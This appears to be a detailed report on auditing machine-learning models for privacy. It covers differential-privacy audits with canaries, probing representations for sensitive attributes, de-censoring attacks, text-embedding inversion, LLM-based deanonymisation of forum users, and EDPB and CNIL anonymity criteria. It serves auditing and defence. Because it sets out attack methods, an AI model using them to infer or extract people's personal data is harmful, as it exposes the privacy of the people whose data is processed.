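Tramèr and colleagues took one image from the MNIST test set, gave it a wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus this image, then guessed that a model had been trained with the image whenever its loss on the image was below 2.64. They made this guess for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. At a false positive rate of 0.174%, the claimed guarantee allows a true positive rate of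 at most about 0.22%, but the measured rate was 4.9%. After allowing for chance, they concluded that epsilon was above 2.79, more than 13 times the claimed value. The probability of reaching this conclusion by luck was below one in ten billion.

Tramèr and colleagues trained over 250,000 models for the audit, including those they used to choose the image and the threshold, but 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence. Training 1,000 models takes about eight hours on one graphics processor.

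The cause was a mistake in how the code scaled the noise. The code averaged the loss over a batch, which divided each image's gradient by the batch size before clipping. The developers had assumed this division came after clipping, so they divided the noise by the batch size as well. With batches of 4,096 images, the noise was about 4,000 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise.

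An audit of finished models can reveal such a bug but does not locate it. Cebere, Erb and their co-workers built a tool that examines the program's individual steps. It runs the code on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the code on a dataset that differs by one record, feeding in the recorded outputs. If a calculation that should not depend on the data still gives a different result, private data has leaked into it. The tool also checks whether the input to each noisy step changed by more than the programmer's stated limit. This takes much less computation than training thousands of models, but the tester needs the source code.

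### Thresholds chosen after seeing the scores

Tramèr and colleagues chose their threshold on a separate set of models, which they then discarded. Many other auditors try every threshold on the same scores and report the one that gives the highest bound. This favours thresholds that did well by luck, so the stated confidence level no longer holds.

Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, used simulated audits with a known privacy level to measure the effect of choosing the best threshold after seeing the results. A bound with 95% confidence should exceed the true level at most 5% of the time, but these bounds exceeded it in up to 19.4% of audits, and larger samples made the problem worse. An auditor who chooses the threshold this way could wrongly accuse a developer whose code is correct.

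The researchers also used valid methods to recalculate the bounds from five published audits and got results 5% to 93% lower. The largest drop was in an audit of a model with a proved epsilon of 1, where the bound fell from 0.54 to 0.04. Part of the reduction comes from the valid methods being conservative, so the original bounds were not necessarily wrong by that much.

Dorseuil and colleagues suggest five-fold selection as a reasonable default. The auditor splits the scores into five parts, chooses a threshold on one part and calculates the bound on the other four. The auditor repeats this for each part and reports the highest of the five bounds. Because the auditor picks the highest, each bound has to hold with 99% confidence for the reported one to hold with 95%.

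### Auditing with one training run

Training hundreds of models is out of the question for a large model. Steinke and colleagues showed how to audit with a single run by testing many canaries at once:

1. Prepare a set of canaries and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. Train the model once.
3. Give each canary a score, such as how much training lowered the model's loss on it.
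4. Guess "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses.

Before training, the odds that a canary is in the data are even. If delta is zero, the model can shift those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε / (e^ε + 1). That is 73% for an epsilon of 1, 88% for 2 and 98% for 4. If 900 of 1,000 guesses are right, epsilon is at least about 2.0 with 95% confidence. Steinke and colleagues proved that this calculation remains valid, with a correction for delta, even though all the canaries share one model and their scores are not independent.

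A test of the method on CIFAR-10 used 5,000 canaries. They lowered the model's accuracy only from 78% to 76%, so they could be included in the training data of a model meant for use. For proved epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The auditor could see every intermediate version of the model and insert artificial gradients. The bounds were much looser when the auditor used ordinary images and saw only the final model, and adding more normal training data loosened them further.

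The method also loses accuracy because its proof has to cover contrived algorithms that occasionally leak many canaries together, which in effect multiplies delta by 100 to 1,000. In a simulation with a true epsilon of 4.38, the best lower bound was 2.68. The published bounds were also too high, because Steinke and colleagues chose the number of guesses afterwards. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the audit with a valid method, the bound fell by 34% at an epsilon of 1 and by 13% at an epsilon of 8.

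Later methods extract more information from a single run. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, use the scores themselves instead of reducing them to "in" and "out", which gives higher bounds when the auditor can see inside the training process. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) describes canaries designed to be easy to detect without disturbing one another. These canaries worked clearly better than mislabelled images at an epsilon of 10, but at an epsilon of 1 every type of canary gave a bound close to zero, and results varied widely between runs. One-run audits are therefore better at catching a gross error, such as missing noise, than at confirming a strict guarantee.

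### What a low bound can mean

The evidence that DP-SGD's proved epsilon is close to the true one is weaker than it looks. According to Modi and colleagues, audits have come within about 30% of the proved epsilon in many settings. But in one of the best-known audits, a correction by Dorseuil and colleagues lowered the bounds for proved epsilons of 4 and above from 78% to 88% of the proved value to 46% to 75%.

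Modi and colleagues also showed that a developer can lower the measured bound without changing the proved one. They added a filter to DP-SGD that drops unusual records during training, and proved that the original guarantee still holds. The measured epsilon fell to about zero against a wide range of input canaries, with little loss of accuracy. The filter may have made the model more private in practice, or it may only remove the canaries that current audits rely on, so a measured epsilon near zero cannot replace a proof.

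### Language models

Audits of language models often give low bounds on epsilon. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) describes audits of a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Enron emails with proved epsilons of 4 and 8. The measured epsilon was mostly above 1 when training changed all the weights, but not always when it changed only a LoRA adapter. Models with the same proved epsilon can also leak very different amounts depending on batch size, learning rate and training length, so a developer choosing these settings should also measure the leak.

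Better canaries help here too. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write emails with its randomness turned up, to produce unusual but readable text. They inserted 3,000 of these canaries into the Enron data, held out another 3,000, and fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on the data. Each canary's score was the increase in its log-probability during fine-tuning. These canaries leaked more readily than earlier types.

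Mitchell's team also tested whether it is safe to release only synthetic emails from the fine-tuned model. They trained a second model on these emails and ran the same membership test on it. The test detected canaries even when their influence was spread thinly over the whole synthetic dataset. The main experiments used models without differential privacy, so they measured leakage and did not check a guarantee.

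PrivacyGuard, Meta's toolkit, can turn attack results into an epsilon in two ways, and both need care when used to refute a claim. The first repeatedly resamples the canaries to get a confidence interval at each threshold, then reports the highest upper bound. This is a cautious estimate of leakage, but only a lower bound could refute a claim. Melis and colleagues also note that training on all the canaries at once violates the method's assumption of independence. The second is a one-run method, for which they choose the number of guesses that gives the highest epsilon, but an auditor should fix that number in advance.

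All these audits need control over the training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Even and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for outsiders who have only a released model, some examples known to be in its training data and some known not to be. The two sets may differ in date, a problem that misled early membership studies, so the auditor corrects the results for whatever a classifier can predict about membership from the examples alone. The method gave bounds above zero for a CIFAR-10 model and a small GPT-2 model, but it loses power when the two sets differ greatly.

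### Questions to ask about a published guarantee

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (NIST SP 800-226, by Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) helps buyers assess claims such as a vendor's promise that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. NIST arranges the questions in a pyramid in which each level depends on those below it. The top level contains the direct measures of the guarantee, including epsilon. The middle level covers things that can undermine it, such as poor security, and the base covers underlying factors such as how the organisation collected the data. *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the compliance firm Captain Compliance, also lists the unit of privacy, which is what counts as one record. An evaluator should therefore ask for epsilon, delta and the unit together, then ask who can see the raw data and how the developer tested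 the code.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a language model with a billion parameters, trained from scratch with DP-SGD. The unit matters when interpreting these values, which apply to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they limit any membership test for one such sequence to a true positive rate of about 0.74%.

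A long document fills several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee treats each copy of a sequence as a separate unit. For a text that appears in seven sequences, the rule for groups gives an epsilon of 14, which is too weak to rule out a membership test that succeeds every time at the same false positive rate. A more careful calculation might give a tighter bound, but the published guarantee does not cover whole documents or people.

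Sinha and colleagues ran the prefix test for extraction on about a million samples of training text. They found no copies, either exact or matching to within 10%, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had reproduced some text. If the samples are representative, fewer than about 3 in a million such passages can be extracted this way.

This is good evidence against verbatim copying but a weak check on epsilon, because a membership test can detect much fainter traces of a record. A model trained with too little noise might also have passed. The VaultGemma report gives no lower bound on epsilon. The developers could have obtained one by including canaries in the training run. Outsiders cannot add canaries to a released model, so they would need the zero-run method and reliable knowledge of some of its training text.

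## Measuring what a model has learned beyond its task

The leakage tests in the last three sections concern people whose records were in the training data. Overlearning affects anyone whose data the trained model processes, and training with differential privacy does not prevent it. Suppose a phone app guesses a user's mood from a photograph. To keep the photograph private, the phone runs the model's first layers and sends only their output, called a representation, to the company's server, which runs the rest. This technique, known as model partitioning, protects the user only if the representation reveals little besides mood.

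*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) introduced two tests for overlearning. One measures what a representation reveals, and the other measures how much a model helps someone build a tool to recognise a sensitive attribute.

### Probing and re-purposing

The first test trains a probe on the model's representations:

1. Collect inputs with known values of the attribute, such as faces labelled by race. They need not come from the audited model's own dataset.
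2. Run them through the model and save each representation.
3. Train a probe to predict the attribute from the representation.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on new inputs and compare it with always guessing the most common value.

The tester needs the representations but not the weights. The second test, re-purposing, does need the weights:

1. Keep the model's layers up to a chosen point and attach a new, untrained classifier.
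2. Fine-tune the result on a small dataset labelled with the sensitive attribute.
3. Train a model of the same design from scratch on the same small dataset.
4. Subtract the second model's accuracy from the first's.

A positive difference means that what the model learned for its original task also helps with the sensitive one. Song and Shmatikov ran both tests on seven datasets. They probed the last layer before the output, where one might expect the model to have discarded everything unrelated to its task.

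| Dataset | Task | Sensitive attribute | Majority guess | Probe accuracy | Re-purposing gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Gender from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 0.3 to 4.7 |
| FaceScrub | Gender from a face | Identity | 1.4% | 33.7% | 7.0 to 15.1 |
| Places365 | Indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 2.1 to 4.4 |
| Twitter | Author's age | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 7.3 to 13.0 |
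| Yelp | Review score | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 0.3 to 8.5 |
| PIPA | Identity from a face | Whether two faces share a photograph | 68.5% | 88.0% | 1.3 to 6.5 |
| Health | Mortality index above zero | Age band | 16.0% | 32.5% | −1.2 to 0.4 |

In every case, the probe was more accurate than always guessing the most common class. When a model was trained only to tell men from women, a probe on its representations identified the correct person out of 500 a third of the time.

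A model can learn features that reveal an attribute even if that attribute never varied in its training data. Song and Shmatikov trained four gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and probed them with faces of four races. The probes predicted race with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, almost the same as for the classifier trained on all races. The single-race classifiers had apparently learned general facial features that were enough to distinguish races.

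Always guessing the majority class is a weak baseline, though, because a photograph shows a person's race and almost any transformation of the photograph will preserve some of that information. Probing an untrained copy of the network as well would show how much of the result comes from training.

The paper also describes the attributes as statistically unrelated to the tasks, which is wrong for at least two datasets. Its evidence is Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The printed values are 0.044 for gender and identity and 0.052 for indoor/outdoor and scene type. Both should be 1, because a person's identity determines their gender label, and a scene type such as kitchen determines whether the scene is indoors. Dividing by the larger number of categories in the formula, instead of the smaller, gives roughly the printed values. Because gender and identity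 are related, some of the identity result follows from gender alone, although a calculation below shows that it is not much. The association between gender and race in UTKFace is weak under either formula.

The re-purposing results are less uniform. Song and Shmatikov used datasets 2% to 10% of the original size. On FaceScrub, the re-purposed model was 15.1 points more accurate than the one trained from scratch at 4% (roughly 2,400 photographs, or five per person). On the Health data, it was less accurate in three of the five comparisons and never gained more than 0.35 points, although they write that re-purposed models always outperform those trained from scratch. The gains also varied irregularly as the dataset grew, so a tester should repeat each comparison with several random seeds.

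Song and Shmatikov offer a partial explanation for overlearning. They compared models trained for gender with models trained for race or identity, and found that the lower layers learned very similar features early in training. They suspect that varied data encourages this. A gender classifier trained on photographs of 500 people ended up further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of photographs of 50 people.

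### What a probe's accuracy means

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, while studying whether a language model's representations contain parts of speech, such as noun or verb. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can only predict such tags by memorising them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

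| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe at the real task but far better at memorising. Reducing it to 10 hidden units made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably help. Ranking layers by selectivity can also give a different order than ranking them by accuracy. The model's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

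*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption behind control tasks. Its own method reached 74.5% on random tags, although other tests suggested it was a restrained probe. If a representation identifies a word, any tag attached to that word can be recovered from it, even a random one, so success on the control task does not necessarily come from the probe.

In a privacy audit, this kind of memorisation matters most when the data includes several records per person. If photographs of the same man are in both the probe's training set and its test set, the probe can identify him and output the race label it memorised. An auditor can detect this problem by giving each person a random label and training the same probe on those labels, and can avoid it by testing only on people who are not in the training set.

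The right strength for a probe depends on its purpose. To find out whether an outsider could recover an attribute, a tester should try the strongest probes available, as an attacker would, and evaluate them on data from new people. A weak, selective probe is better for studying how the model organises information. Plotting the representations cannot replace either kind of probe. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found no visible grouping by sensitive attribute when it plotted X-ray representations in two dimensions, yet trained classifiers could still detect sensitive attributes.

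### Information a model contains and information it uses

Even a perfect probe shows only that someone can compute the attribute from the representation. To learn whether a model relies on the attribute, a tester has to change the representation and see whether the model's answers change, as the chest X-ray study described earlier did for sex and race.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that uses the internal values of the language model Gemma 2 9B to predict whether a statement is true. They split these values into 16,384 features and ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affect the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped the model's true-or-false answer on 13–27% of statements, depending on how many they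 removed. Removing features that ranked high only by probe weight flipped the answer on 6% of statements, and removing random features flipped it on 1%.

A model can also encode demographic information that barely affects its predictions. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, had Mistral 7B predict how different groups of Americans answer survey questions. At some points inside the model, the distances between its representations of the groups matched the real differences in their opinions fairly well. But replacing the whole demographic description in the prompt changed the predictions by less than 2% of their error.

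A failed probe does not show that a model ignores an attribute. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer values that changed the answer when swapped between images, although probes could recover little about the count from them.

Whether the model uses the attribute matters for a discrimination complaint, which concerns the model's decisions, but it hardly matters for privacy. If a phone sends a server a representation from which the server's owner can compute the user's race, the user has lost control of that information even if the model never used it to estimate mood.

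### Censoring an attribute

Developers have tried to remove sensitive attributes from representations, a practice called censoring. One approach is adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict the attribute from the representation while the model learns its task. The training algorithm adjusts the model both to do its task well and to make the second network's predictions inaccurate. A weight called gamma sets how much the second goal counts.

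The other approach limits information directly. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an input x, a task label y, a sensitive attribute s and a representation z, training maximises

I(z, y) − β × I(z, x) − λ × I(z, s)

The first term rewards information about the task. The second penalises information about the input in general, and the third penalises information about the sensitive attribute. Exact values are impractical to compute, so the software optimises an approximation.

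Song and Shmatikov tried both approaches, but did not apply information limits to the Twitter data. Each cell below gives the results without censoring, with adversarial training and with information limits, in that order.

| Dataset | Task accuracy | Probe accuracy on the attribute | Majority guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 90.4%, 90.2%, 88.2% | 62.2%, 53.3%, 53.3% | 42.5% |
| FaceScrub | 98.8%, 97.9%, 97.7% | 33.7%, 30.2%, 10.6% | 1.4% |
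| Places365 | 91.4%, 90.8%, 89.8% | 31.0%, 12.6%, 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Health | 84.3%, 80.2%, 82.6% | 32.5%, 32.0%, 26.6% | 16.0% |
| PIPA | 77.3%, 52.0%, 29.6% | 88.0%, 70.0%, 82.0% | 68.5% |
| Twitter | 76.2%, 58.0%, – | 38.5%, 34.3%, – | 6.9% |

On Twitter, adversarial training lowered task accuracy by 18 points but lowered accuracy at identifying the author by only 4. On PIPA, information limits ruined task accuracy and still left most of the leak. Song and Shmatikov conclude that censored models either fail at their task or keep leaking. Places365 fits this less well, because information limits there brought the probe close to guessing while lowering the model's task accuracy by 1.6 points.

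Earlier studies reported better protection from adversarial training, partly because they tested it with logistic regression, a weaker adversary than the one used in training. Increasing gamma, the weight given to the adversarial objective, did not reliably improve protection, and on UTKFace and Yelp it made the attribute easier to infer.

An attacker can also try to undo the censoring. In Song and Shmatikov's de-censoring attack, the attacker trains a separate model to recognise the attribute from raw inputs, then trains a small network to make censored representations resemble that model's. A probe then predicts the attribute from the converted representations. Against adversarial training, this raised accuracy on race from 53.3% to 59.4%, recovering about two thirds of what censoring had hidden. On FaceScrub it raised identification from 30.2% to 40.4%. (The paper reports a gain of 12.24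 points, but its figures give 10.14.) The ordinary probe had reached only 33.7% on the uncensored model, so it must have understated the leak. A probe, like an attack on training data, only establishes a lower bound on what leaks.

Censoring the last layer does little to prevent re-purposing, because an attacker can build on an earlier one. On FaceScrub, re-purposing the third layer of a model censored at its last layer still gave a gain of 7.4 points. Mild censoring of the third layer cut the gain from any layer to 1.5 points or less and lowered task accuracy by 0.6 points. Doubling the strength of the censoring lowered task accuracy by 45 points, so the strength must be tuned carefully.

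Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, found a similar problem in a language model that summarises hospital stays. They tested whether a probe could identify which of five race categories the hospital had recorded for a patient. The categories were equal in size, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Censoring one vector, the model's internal values at the last token of the prompt, lowered a linear probe's accuracy on it from 23.0% to 20.3%, a small drop because the vector revealed little to begin with. Accuracy on another vector, the average over all the prompt's tokens, stayed at about 32%. Further training brought accuracy on the first vector back up to 22.7%. A classifier given only the generated summaries identified the recorded race 29.9% of the time, about as often as with summaries written by people. An audit should therefore test the final version of the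 model, including every vector that the system stores or sends and the output text.

### A limit on least privilege

A representation censored for one attribute may still leak others. The principle of least privilege would require a representation to reveal nothing beyond the task. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* defines this requirement precisely and proves that, under one condition, no useful representation can satisfy it.

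The definition measures leakage as a gain over guessing:

gain = log₂(accuracy of the best guess with the representation / accuracy of the best guess without it)

A gain of 1 bit means the representation doubles the accuracy. For the FaceScrub identities, the probe's gain is log₂(33.65 / 1.42), or about 4.6 bits. A perfect probe would have gained 6.1 bits.

Some of that gain may be unavoidable. A person who uses a gender classifier has to reveal the gender label, and with it everything the label implies. The paper calls this the task's fundamental leakage. It can be surprising. In one set of face photographs, the label "attractive" was correlated with gender, so a service that only rated attractiveness would also reveal something about gender. To leave out this part, the paper uses a conditional gain:

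conditional gain = log₂(accuracy of the best guess with the representation and the label / accuracy of the best guess with the label alone)

Suppose that always guessing an attribute's most common value is right 60% of the time, guessing from the task label is right 70%, and guessing from the label and the representation together is right 84%. The total gain is log₂(84 / 60), or 0.49 bits, but the conditional gain is log₂(84 / 70), or 0.26 bits.

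The 4.6-bit figure for identity compares the probe with someone who does not know the gender label, so it is not conditional on gender. Song and Shmatikov did not report how well the label alone identifies people, but their figures let us calculate an upper limit. The best strategy using only the label is to name the most common man for every male face and the most common woman for every female one. The most common person makes up 1.42% of the photographs, so this strategy would be right at most 2.84% of the time. The conditional gain is therefore at least log₂(33.65 / 2.84), or about 3.6 bits, so most of the leak remains after accounting for gender.

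A representation satisfies least privilege with parameter γ if its conditional gain is at most γ for every possible attribute. The theorem shows that no such representation can have a gain above γ for the task itself. For example, if a smile detector is right 90% of the time and guessing is right 50% of the time, the detector's task gain is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. Its representation must then have a conditional gain of at least 0.85 bits for some attribute.

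The condition is that every label has some chance of being correct for every input. This is plausible for subjective labels such as "smiling", on which annotators disagree, or for data with random labelling errors. The proof has three steps:

1. The largest gain for any attribute depends only on how the model maps inputs to representations. It is log₂ of a sum over all possible representations, where each contributes the highest probability that any input gives it.
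2. The largest conditional gain has the same formula, restricted to inputs that are compatible with a given label. If every label is possible for every input, the restriction excludes nothing, so knowing the label does not reduce the maximum.
3. The representation carries information about the label only through the input, so the task gain cannot exceed this maximum.

An exception is a task where the input completely determines the label, such as saying whether a printed number is even. The model can then send only the label, which reveals nothing else. The paper leaves open whether a better compromise is possible in the intermediate case, where the label is certain for some inputs but not for others.

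The theorem guarantees only that some attribute leaks, and that attribute may be contrived and of no practical interest. The theorem applies even to a model that sends a single yes-or-no answer. If both answers occur and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the formula in step 1 gives log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Few people would call that a serious privacy failure, so the theorem alone is a poor reason to reject a model.

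The paper's experiments are more useful to an auditor because they tested ordinary attributes. The researchers trained models on one of 12 attributes of about 13,000 face photographs, then tried to infer the others. For every task, at least one other attribute had a conditional gain larger than the model's gain on the task. A model trained to detect smiles could be used to infer whether someone was white, and one trained to detect oval faces could be used to infer gender. When the researchers censored the attribute that leaked most, it leaked less but another leaked more. An auditor should therefore test a list of attributes and retest the whole list after censoring any of them.

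### Attributes in shared embeddings

Many organisations now store and share representations, usually called embeddings, as products in their own right. A hospital might release embeddings of brain scans, believing they are anonymous. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, tested five public models that produce such embeddings, none of which had learned to identify people. A probe predicted the recorded sex of patients it had not trained on with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for women and men) of 90.9% on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

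The embeddings also linked different scans of the same patient. For the most revealing model, a scan's closest match came from the same person more than 90% of the time on a dataset of 150 people. The best result on the other dataset, of 69 people, was 99%. Both tests favoured the attacker, because the collections were small and every patient had at least one other scan in them. Matching would be harder in a national archive.

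Text embeddings can reveal the text itself. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained models to reconstruct text from the embeddings of three systems. They recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions exactly, apart from capital letters and spacing, from text-embedding-3-small, the most revealing of the three. The texts were 60–80 characters long, so the result does not show how much of a longer medical note someone could recover. Simple probes can also find attributes in text embeddings. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained small classifiers on embeddings of Reddit comments to predict attributes including gender, country of origin and personality type. The classifiers often beat a naive guess, but the results depended on the attribute and the subject of the comments.

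Some language models also keep a running summary of the conversation, called a recurrent state, as a fixed-size block of numbers. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a probe to 0.149% of these numbers after the model had processed an invented person's conversation, which contained a private fact with four possible values. For people not in its training data, the probe identified the fact 69% of the time in one run and 83% in another, compared with 25% for guessing. Probes could also predict personal attributes of people who wrote comments, including people not in the probes' training data. A service that deletes the visible text of a conversation but keeps the state can therefore still expose private information.

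### Large models that infer attributes directly

A user can query a large language model directly, without a probe, for example by pasting in someone's comments and asking how old the writer is. The model can infer personal attributes from clues such as references to school holidays or local weather, even if it never saw the writer's data in training. To measure this ability, a tester uses a standard prompt on texts whose writers' attributes are known and scores each attribute separately.

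Robin Staab and colleagues (2024) did this with 520 real Reddit profiles and eight attributes. *SPARC* (2026) notes that the profiles were too sensitive to publish, so researchers often use SynthPAI, a public set of over 7,800 comments that language models wrote as invented people. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of around 50% for open models. Such an average depends on the mix of attributes, because random guessing is right half the time for an attribute with two values but hardly ever for a city.

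Results vary a lot between attributes. In tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking, *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) found that 67% of its inferences about where users lived scored high for accuracy, compared with 45% for family composition. When *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) gave models people's pictures as well as their posts, the average score on visible traits such as gender and appearance rose from 4.37 to 28.53, but income remained hard to infer. *MultiPriv* (2025) tested more than 50 models that handle both images and text and concluded that the danger comes more from reasoning, such as linking clues across several pictures, than from recognising what is in any one picture. Scores for older models may therefore understate the risk from newer ones that reason better.

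A model can identify someone by combining weak inferences about details such as their age, city and occupation, and an audit that tests each inference separately can miss this. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents with web search the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names, links and other direct identifiers. The agents correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers could check the answers because all 338 users had linked their accounts to their real identities. People who try to stay anonymous are probably harder to identify.

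### Properties of the whole training set

All the tests above infer something about the person behind one input. Property inference targets a fact about the whole training set, such as the share of women in it or whether it includes patients from a certain clinic. That fact can expose a business secret or embarrass a group, even if it reveals nothing about any individual.

One way to test whether a model reveals a property of its training data is to use reference models. The tester trains some on datasets that have the property and others on datasets that lack it, then trains a meta-classifier to tell them apart and applies it to the audited model. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* cites work by Karan Ganju and colleagues (2018), who did this using the weights of simple neural networks. The order of the neurons also complicates weight analysis, and they designed their meta-classifier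 to ignore it. Song and Shmatikov note from earlier work that in federated learning, the updates participants send can also reveal properties of the data they have just trained on.

Differential privacy offers little protection here, because it limits the effect of single records, and a property of the whole dataset depends on many. Raising the share of women in a dataset of 10,000 people from 40% to 50% means changing 1,000 records. If epsilon is 1 for a single record, group privacy gives an epsilon of at least 1,000 for this change, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful protection. A developer who wants to keep such a fact secret has to test separately whether the model reveals it.

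## Using test results to judge legal compliance

The tests in the previous sections produce rates and probabilities, but regulators and courts have to answer yes-or-no questions, and the law rarely sets a threshold for what is good enough. Under European data protection law, the first question is whether a trained model is itself personal data.

### When a model counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Information is anonymous, and outside the GDPR, if nobody could identify the person using "all the means reasonably likely to be used". If a model is anonymous, its developer can share and run it without GDPR duties for the data it learned from.

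The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explained when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Some models, such as one fine-tuned to mimic a particular person's voice, cannot pass this test. The Opinion guides authorities but does not bind courts.

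The likelihood has to be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning any person the data is about, so an average over the training set is not enough. The CIFAR-10 experiments showed that the average can be low even when an attack almost always identifies a particular record, and the likelihood for that record would determine the result. Exact-match extraction tests can also miss relevant cases because, as the EDPB recognises, personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate. Authorities should also consider direct access to the model, so testing it only through a filtered chat window is an incomplete assessment.

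The developer has to supply the evidence that a model is anonymous. The EDPB suggests that authorities look for records of who tested the model, when, how and with what results, and for an analysis of the ratio of training data to parameters. If an authority cannot confirm from this evidence that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability principle, even if nobody has extracted data from the model.

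### What 3,000 failed extractions establish

Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a language model on patient letters. A tester tries 3,000 times to extract one patient's diagnosis, using the same prompt and letting the model pick its tokens at random each time. Every try fails. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of 3,000 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

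If an attack fails in all of 3,000 independent tries, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds at most about 0.1% of the time. For n failed tries with no successes, this upper limit is approximately 3/n. Greedy decoding doesn't provide independent tries because it repeats the same output for the same prompt, so 3,000 repetitions would count as one.

If the attack's success rate is at the limit of 0.1% per try, an attacker who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this chance is at most 1%, the tester would need almost 900,000 tries without a success.

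The result would be weaker still if the tester had tried once to extract the diagnosis of each of 3,000 patients. The 0.1% limit would then apply only to the average success rate across patients. If the tester had picked the 3,000 at random from a million, the result would be compatible with nearly 1,000 patients whose diagnoses can be extracted on every attempt. For any single patient tested once, the upper limit on the success rate is 95%.

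The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", but it cites the EU Court of Justice's 2016 judgment in *Breyer*. The court considered the risk of identification insignificant if the law prohibits identification or if it would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour. If a query costs a tenth of a cent and 0.1% of queries succeed, an attacker would spend about one dollar on average to extract the diagnosis, which is hardly disproportionate. For a public model, 3,000 tries without a leak are therefore too few to support a claim of anonymity. They would be stronger evidence for an internal model that logs every query and allows each employee 20 a day. The EDPB accepts that such a model may need less testing than a public one.

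A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate p directly for each patient's record, without sampling. A value of 10⁻¹² would be much stronger evidence than any feasible number of failed tries. But it would still apply only to the prompts and wordings tested, and the EDPB treats successful tests against known attacks as evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

### CNIL's procedure and the PANAME library

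The French data protection authority, CNIL, turned the EDPB's test into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). The provider first looks for warning signs, such as rare or duplicated records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, overfitting, training without differential privacy, or published attacks on similar models. One sign can be enough to require attack tests, and a model that shows none may still have memorised some of its training data.

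One of CNIL's examples is a model that predicts lung cancer risk from patients' location, medical history and habits. Some areas have few patients in the data, so an attacker might learn from the model's scores whether one of those patients has cancer. CNIL considers these rare records enough reason to run attack tests.

The tester starts with the easiest attack and moves to harder ones. Once an attack succeeds, the provider may stop and assume that all the training data is equally easy to extract. In another of CNIL's examples, a hospital finds that simple queries extract personal data from the public text used in pretraining, but nothing from the medical reports used in fine-tuning. If it stops there, it has to treat the reports as equally easy to extract. Harder attacks on the reports would give a separate estimate, which might justify lighter safeguards.

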